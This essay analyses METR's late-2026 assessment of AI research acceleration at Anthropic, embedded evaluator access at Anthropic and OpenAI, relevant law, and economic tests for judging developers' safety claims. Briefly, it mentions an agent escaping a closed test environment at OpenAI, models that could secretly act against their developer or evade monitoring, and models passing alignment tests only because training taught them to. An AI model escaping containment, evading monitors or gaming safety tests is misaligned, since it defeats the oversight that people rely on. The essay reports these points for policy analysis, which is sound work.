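METR published a separate assessment alongside its review in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, staffing and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data.

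Most of the team, though not all, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that someone can check. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Index of Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
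| Same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight because a researcher who can set up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for computers to run them, and all ten may fail.

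The private data seems to have changed people's minds. The unreleased models make it harder to believe that Anthropic made one big jump and then carried on at the old pace, which someone could argue from the released models alone. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. One of its researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Because the finding surprised the team, it is less open to the suspicion that METR, which exists to warn about dangerous AI, found what it was looking for.

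The cause of the speed-up is less certain than its existence. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that the share is below half. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

If AI doubles the labour that researchers can do, and the company doubles its computing power for experiments to keep them busy, progress doubles. But the extra computing power accounts for 45 per cent of that gain, measured in logarithms. METR had ruled out a different explanation, faster growth in the computing power used to train models. It had also seen private figures that Tadepalli had not, so readers cannot tell whether those figures answer the objection.

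### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR's remark that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

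Anthropic said that the missing details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, though a company worried only about its market share would keep such details private too. If it is right, Anthropic has methods that would speed up the whole industry if they leaked or rivals worked them out, which is one drawback of having another company at the frontier.

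Redactions have not always been so heavy. Early in 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on whether AI agents used inside the companies might escape their developers' control. METR said each company could approve which private evidence went into the public report but had no editorial control. It wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The agents' behaviour may have been less commercially sensitive than the workings of Anthropic's research. If so, inspectors will find it hardest to publish evidence on the speed of AI research, the subject Amodei has warned about most strongly.

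### A threshold in a share prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR finished its assessment. In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before such a sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

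On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy counts expected progress the same as observed progress, so this doesn't change whether Anthropic has met the threshold. It does affect how accurate the August report looks, because Anthropic could have been below two in the summer and still expect a doubling. Outsiders also can't check an expectation until later.

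Anthropic may still have been right to put it that way. METR compared the recent pace with the whole period from March 2024, whereas the policy compares it with the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow for part of METR's period, its models could be improving twice as fast by METR's measure and still fall short by the policy's. A company looking for excuses could also have pointed to how wide METR's range was and waited for better data.

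Such filings are more credible than an essay on the chief executive's website because a company can be held liable for misleading statements in them. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. In its 2015 *Omnicare* decision, the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for describing a risk as hypothetical after it had materialised. A lawyer who knew of that case would be uneasy about "may imminently meet" once METR's findings were public.

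But investors mostly sue over bad news that a company left out, so its lawyers want the prospectus to mention every possible disaster. Alarming passages in a prospectus are therefore weaker evidence of danger than they look, while reassuring ones deserve more attention. The law also protects people who buy shares, not people an AI system might harm. If Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that the world is safer with the company at the frontier, a court would probably treat the claim as vague optimism that no reasonable investor relies on.

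### Who sets the terms

Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", comparing them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, said that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes but can require some redactions. It also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

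Anthropic does not pay METR. METR is funded by donations, which it does not accept from employees of frontier developers, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. It does accept large amounts of free model use from AI companies. During the autumn assessment, METR alone decided its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic controlled what evidence METR could see and publish.

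*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks many of its staff would have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. METR's refusal of payment may also help less than one would hope, since advisers in the experiment by Moore and colleagues leaned towards their clients however they were paid. METR's staff do not answer to Anthropic as those advisers answered to a client, and they published findings that embarrassed the company, but they would find it hard to do this work if Anthropic stopped inviting them.

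Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors after a bad report, because a government sent them. If Anthropic ended the access, the public would soon notice and the company would have to explain itself, but outsiders could not see what happened next. Anthropic would be most likely to do this abruptly when inspectors had found something serious.

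OpenAI's evaluators have less room. Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with its own agreed subject. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), quotes many of the terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | It can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
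| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | It sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

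Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce takes no payment for the six-week pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It sees the report before publication and can ask for redactions. Transluce can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

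The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction, because METR's estimate for Anthropic depended partly on models the company had never released. If Transluce made a similar finding at OpenAI, it could tell only the company and its board.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December, Apollo was saying the limits might prevent it from determining whether models can act against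 users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so.

Apollo could say this because it had insisted on what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to this condition as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will publish a list of the requests that OpenAI granted and refused. A refusal may have an innocent commercial reason, but a company that refuses most of the requests relevant to one safety claim gives outsiders a reason to doubt that claim, even if they never learn what it withheld.

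### What the law can compel

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The state therefore receives some information about unreleased models even if a company doesn't invite outside evaluators in, but the company writes the summaries itself.

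SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption protects companies that make honest mistakes and, if Kunda is right about motivated reasoning, many that deceive themselves.

The law's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. This meets part of what *A Right to Warn* asked for in 2024, because employees can report a danger even if no law has been broken. But the law does not protect contractors, or anyone who takes confidential test results to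 a newspaper.

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the Act. A developer that dislikes the findings can't end the inspections without leaving the European market. METR has a small contract to advise the EU's AI Office on risks from loss of control, so inspectors with legal powers can draw on some of the same expertise.

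The US Congress could also subpoena METR's full report and whatever else Anthropic knows, a step the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed and Mowshowitz endorses. That could reveal to members of Congress what was redacted, though they would then have to keep the commercial secrets confidential.

### What inspectors cannot see

Legal powers don't help when nobody knows how to measure what is being inspected. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not yet make safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. A model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to pass them. METR warned in 2025 that its own review practices would not stand up to a developer trying to game them. Inspectors can catch a miscounted survey answer or a gap in a monitoring system more reliably than they can tell whether the risk from a new model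 is 12 per cent or 18 per cent.

If they could settle that, they would have one of the numbers the weak claim depends on. But the claim also depends on what would happen without the developer. METR's staff can learn what Anthropic's executives believe about Google or China, but not whether Google would slow down if Anthropic stopped. Google's managers may not know themselves, and when it happens they may decide differently from what they now expect.

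Inspectors who work at several companies can test the claim a little further. They could run the same tests at each company to check whether a developer really is more careful than its rivals. They might also find internal records of a company launching early or cutting a test short because a competitor had moved, which would help show how strongly developers react to one another. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its confidentiality agreements limit what it can tell the public about either. The frontier companies it lists as past partners are all American, and include Google DeepMind and Meta but not xAI. Inspectors have therefore seen least of the companies whose behaviour matters most to the race premise, including the Chinese developers.

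## How an outsider can assess the claim

Most people will never see what METR's staff saw at Anthropic, and METR can't know what Google or the Chinese government would do if Anthropic stopped. But anyone can observe what a developer says, what it gives up and what it declines to publish. Economists have worked out when each of these should change a listener's beliefs.

### Talk, sacrifice and silence

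Cheap talk means statements that a speaker can make without effort or penalty and that nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models an expert who knows something a listener needs to know before acting, but who wants a somewhat different action from the one that would suit the listener. The paper shows that the expert can then convey only rough categories, which get rougher as the two sides' interests diverge.

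Suppose a regulator decides how much freedom to give a developer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right amount equals the safety of the developer's system, which only the developer knows. To the regulator, every value on the scale is equally likely. The developer always wants 0.1 more freedom than is right. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would inflate them, so the developer can credibly report only whether safety is above or below 0.3. The regulator grants 0.15 if told "below" and 0.65 if told "above", the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two grants, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. Developers on either side of 0.3 do best by telling the truth. If the developer wants at least 0.25 more freedom than is right, the regulator can learn nothing from what the developer says.

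When an interested party puts a risk at 12 per cent, a listener may learn only that it is fairly low. The model behind this conclusion assumes a calculating speaker, and many people at AI companies are sincere, but a biased belief can shift a figure just as a lie does. Companies' claims are more credible when outsiders will eventually be able to check them, because companies have reputations to lose. In 2001 Vijay Krishna and John Morgan added a second expert to the model and found that consulting the second expert always helps the listener if the two lean in opposite directions, but never if they lean the same way.

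A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for someone without the quality it is meant to show. Michael Spence's example in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) was education. Suppose good workers are worth 2 to an employer and bad ones 1, and employers can't tell them apart. A year of study costs a bad worker 1 but a good worker only 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone who has studied for a year and a half, and 1 to everyone else, studying costs good workers 0.75 and raises their pay by 1, so they study. It would cost bad workers 1.5, so they don't. Employers can then use the diploma to identify good workers, even if the course taught nothing useful.

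The signal works only because the diploma costs one kind of worker more than the other. If it cost everyone 0.75, everyone would get one. An expensive act by a developer therefore does not necessarily show that the developer is careful. A careful company loses as much revenue from a delay as a careless one, but it values the extra safety, so its net loss is smaller. Publicity narrows this difference because a careless company also benefits from looking careful.

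Outsiders can also learn from a developer's silence. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why people should be suspicious of a seller who withholds facts that buyers could check. Suppose a developer has measured its system's risk, and the result is equally likely to be 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 per cent. It can withhold the result but can't publish a false one. If listeners assumed that a silent developer had an average result, 12 per cent, a developer with a 4 or an 8 would publish. The average among the silent would then be 16, so a developer with a 12 would publish as well. Only 16 and 20 would remain, and a developer with a 16 would publish to avoid being taken for an 18. Only a developer with a 20 has no reason to publish, so listeners should assume that a silent developer has the worst result.

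This reasoning fails if listeners don't know whether the developer has a result. If there is an even chance that it never ran the test, listeners can't tell a silent developer with a 16 or a 20 from one with nothing to publish. Silence should then raise their estimate only from 12 per cent to about 13.7 per cent. The reasoning also fails if the developer has another reason not to publish, such as to avoid helping rivals, which was Anthropic's explanation for redacting METR's report. It fails too when audiences would react differently to the same result. Proof that a model can automate research might please investors and alarm regulators, so neither group can be sure what a company's silence means.

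Listeners may also be too trusting. In experiments that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, people were not suspicious enough of those who withheld information. An outsider can do better by first finding out whether the evidence exists. If a company promised a report by a certain date, or an evaluator has listed the subjects it could not discuss, the outsider can no longer take the company's silence to mean that it had nothing to publish.

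### Choosing between experts

Outsiders also have to decide which experts to believe on technical questions they can't judge themselves. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that a novice consider how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, and each expert's qualifications, interests, biases and track record.

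Goldman thought an expert's past success might be the novice's best guide, because novices can often check predictions they could never have made. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted. AI developers have made checkable predictions about their models' abilities, and some were accurate. But nobody can check in the same way whether the world is safer with Anthropic in it.

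Goldman was wary of judging a claim by how many experts support it. A thousand followers who would believe a guru whether he was right or wrong add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. More experts help only if they would probably have noticed a mistake. Goldman also thought that when two people disagree and only one has a reason to lie, a novice should trust that person less. In the dispute over AI, however, people on both sides have something to gain.

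### Six tests

These ideas suggest six questions that an outsider can ask about a developer without any private information:

1. Does it state its premises separately? Nobody can check "the world is safer with us" directly, but a China specialist can assess one premise and a security researcher another. Separate premises also show how much has to go right. If five premises are each 80 per cent likely and independent, the chance that all five hold is only 33 per cent.
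2. Did it say beforehand what would change its mind? A clever company can explain away almost any event afterwards. If it has named the event in advance, outsiders can see whether it happened and what the company did.
3. Does it recheck the race premise? That premise can justify nearly everything else a developer does, and it can become false without anyone telling the people who rely on it, as it did during the Manhattan Project.
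4. Does it support rules that would bind it as well as its rivals? A company that carries on only for fear of being overtaken should welcome a rule that stops everyone. One that uses the race as an excuse will tend to find something wrong with each rule. Outsiders still have to ask whom the rule would hurt most, since a leading company may be glad to freeze the rankings.
5. Would a purely commercial firm have done the same? If it would, the act gives no evidence about the developer's judgement or motives, however much good it does.
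6. Do disinterested people with the same facts agree? They have the developer's evidence without its motives, so their agreement makes it less likely that the motives produced the conclusion.

An outsider can use the likelihood ratio to turn the answers into a rough estimate. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 0.25, that a developer is trustworthy, meaning that one could rely on its judgement of its own risks and conduct. The developer then does something three times as likely from a trustworthy developer as from an untrustworthy one. This triples the odds to 0.75, a probability of about 43 per cent. A second, independent act of the same kind would raise the probability to 69 per cent.

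An outsider can come to trust the developer much more and still be only slightly more confident in the weak claim, because that claim depends so much on what rivals would have done. Suppose the claim is 70 per cent likely to be true if the developer is trustworthy and 40 per cent likely if it isn't. Raising the probability that the developer is trustworthy from 20 to 43 per cent then raises the probability of the claim only from 46 to 53 per cent.

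### The proposals to slow down

In the autumn of 2026, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits on the pace of AI progress. Amodei proposed three steps in a September essay. Anthropic would first let evaluators work inside the company, whatever others did. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits, and governments would try to coordinate with China. On 30 November, Amodei added principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier; Parekh (2026), in *AI*, sets out these principles. Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as releases. The law would also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help to improve its successors.

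On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. To measure progress they favoured perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the week before. It measures how badly a model predicts text:

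perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was about as unsure as someone choosing between eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better. The average inside the brackets is called the loss.

Both companies state their premises fairly well. Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and building it safely is possible. Pachocki lists four weaknesses in his own proposal, including that it leaves out progress made after a model's initial training on text. Neither company estimates how likely its premises are to be true.

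The developers are less good at saying what would change their minds. In November Amodei wrote that he believes safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders can't observe what he believes, and he names no test result or incident that would persuade him, so they would have almost no way to tell whether he had kept the promise. OpenAI's first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That condition is better because others could check it, but Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

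Amodei has already changed his mind once. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but that an extra year or two would be very valuable now. This reasoning is sensible, but it would be stronger evidence of good judgement if he had said in 2023 how capable models would have to become before a slowdown was worthwhile.

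Amodei has partly rechecked the race premise. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Outsiders can compare these figures with test results for released models. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also argues that the American lead is large enough to allow for reasonable precautions, so he seems to accept losing some of it. But he still presents the danger of authoritarian states building powerful AI first as a reason never to pause, without saying what China would have to do to make a pause acceptable.

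Amodei and Altman, who lead rival American companies, now both say they want to slow down together. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. Amodei points out in his September essay that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. If the law is the main obstacle, we would expect the two companies to ask jointly for permission to coordinate and to publish the terms they would accept. If they get permission and still don't agree, the main obstacle was something other than the law.

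The proposed law would bind Anthropic. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. This goes further than the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October, which would have overridden some state laws. Critics may have persuaded or embarrassed him into changing his position. The next bill Anthropic supports should show whether the change is real.

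Rules that apply equally to every developer can still favour the leader. Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and Karpf points out that Anthropic was by then beating OpenAI and had made a profit for two quarters in a row. On the other hand, a rule that covered only companies near the frontier would let the others catch up. A compulsory wait would also set back companies that rely heavily on AI for their research, as Anthropic does, the most.

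### What Anthropic and OpenAI gave up

Anthropic also took several steps on its own, which Amodei called experiments rather than permanent commitments. The table gives each step an invented likelihood ratio for the claim that Anthropic is trustworthy.

| Step | Invented ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 1.2 | Cheap, and safety work can continue in the meantime |
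| Delaying the next big training run by at least six weeks | 1.5 | Expensive in a close race, but better security also protects trade secrets |
| Moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security | 2 | They include senior people who would otherwise make models more capable |
| Pausing the general release of new frontier models | 1.5 | Loses sales, but also avoids blame for misuse |

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The release pause is due to last until Anthropic has better filters against misuse. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause is meant to let safety and security keep up with development. The 14-day wait could also grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines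 plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Multiplying the four ratios gives 5.4, which would take an outsider from 20 per cent to 57 per cent. But that treats the steps as independent, even though Amodei announced them in a single essay. Anthropic had sold shares to the public on 19 November, as a photograph with Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) shows, so a company that wanted good publicity might have chosen all the steps together eleven days later. It would be safer to count the steps as one act with a ratio of perhaps 2, which gives 33 per cent.

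Anthropic's share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, according to Parekh. Prices move for many reasons, but investors who thought the steps would badly hurt the company would more likely have sold. Häggström makes the related complaint that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless rivals have to do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay it. Amodei could reply that a lone delay might only let a less careful company finish first, so the disagreement again depends on whether the race premise is true.

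OpenAI's most informative act was probably publishing its loss figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Pachocki's statement that this took some thought because it gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. A commercial firm might have published the figures anyway, since they show rapid recent progress, which investors like. OpenAI also says that pausing its training in September had "a real competitive cost", but it paused because an agent had escaped from a closed test environment, and even a careless company might have stopped after that.

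### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, after OpenAI had shared similar data, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that companies rarely share such data and that he was "responding in kind". This is a small example of Amodei's race to the top, in which one developer's good practice spreads to another, although here Anthropic followed OpenAI.

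Kaplan also argued that limits based on loss have three drawbacks. The first is that loss doesn't reflect what a model later learns from reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Second, Kaplan thinks companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, he fears that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed training tasks seem to have contributed to some recent incidents.

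A company that wanted no limits would also look for faults in its rival's proposal, so it matters whether people outside Anthropic agree with Kaplan. They largely agree with him on the facts. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that even at the same perplexity, open-weight models improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

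Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that companies could cheat. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to any word containing that letter. They expect auditors to notice anything so obvious, though subtler tricks would be harder to catch. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods during a slowdown, and then advance very quickly if the limit were lifted. They still favour the limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, because other measures could fill the gaps. Their criticisms are especially credible because, as supporters of a slowdown, they have more reason to praise a proposed limit than to criticise it.

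Kaplan's remedy counts in his favour. He would add measures of a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The last measure could restrict Anthropic early, since METR had just found that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled. But each extra measure must be negotiated, and a company could use that to postpone any limit. It would be a good sign if Anthropic accepted an imperfect limit on loss while the companies worked out the other measures.

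### Testing the critics

Critics of AI companies have interests too. Some signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the November statement calling Anthropic unsafe, compete with the company or work in the same industry. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs River AI. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models that customers can use instead of Claude. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, and has also advised xAI for a symbolic salary of one dollar.

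A purely commercial rival would readily sign a statement that Anthropic is unsafe, so a rival's signature provides hardly any evidence that it is. About half of the roughly 90 signatories whom the organisers list by name are academics, including several winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Most of these academics have no obvious stake in Anthropic's fortunes, but mathematical skill doesn't help anyone judge a safety policy. All the signatories also endorsed the same text, so their number may overstate how many people reached that view independently.

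The list includes people who want AI to advance faster, such as Guillaume Verdon, and people who want to stop it, such as Holly Elmore of PauseAI US. Agreement between people with opposite biases is usually good evidence, but it is weaker here because people who want fewer rules for AI and people who want no frontier AI at all can both gain if Anthropic loses its reputation for safety.

Readers can check much of the statement themselves. The signatories accuse Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic did weaken them, but it announced the largest change publicly, so "quietly" is fair only for some of the smaller changes. The charge that Anthropic "races to build it first" is a judgement about its conduct, which Amodei disputes. The signatories don't say what Anthropic would have to do for them to call it safe, so they are no clearer than Amodei about what would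 change their minds.

Bengio's appeal to staff at AI companies to join LawZero is weak evidence that its method works, because the head of any growing non-profit might recruit in the same way. He also says he is more confident than ever that people will manage to keep AI under control. This is close to a developer's weak claim, so outsiders should ask him for his premises too. He rejects the argument from the race because, he says, no company or country is ready to build AI safely. That may be true, but companies can build AI without being ready to do it safely. His earlier change of mind is better evidence of his judgement, because he came to doubt the value of his life's work before he had LawZero to promote.

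Campaign groups depend on donors who fear AI, and would struggle to raise money if AI seemed less dangerous. They have far less money at stake than Anthropic does, but in the experiment by Moore and colleagues, advisers' roles biased them regardless of how they were paid. A campaigner's unsupported warning therefore deserves about as little weight as a developer's unsupported reassurance.

Critics' interests matter less often than developers' do, because critics mostly argue from public documents. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy, no matter who points out the difference. Few critics need the kind of trust that a developer asks for when it gives its view of an unreleased model. When critics do rely on private knowledge, as former employees sometimes do, outsiders should take their interests into account and give their word less weight, as they would with a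 developer. Campaign groups could earn more trust by saying in advance which safeguards or test results would lead them to drop their opposition.
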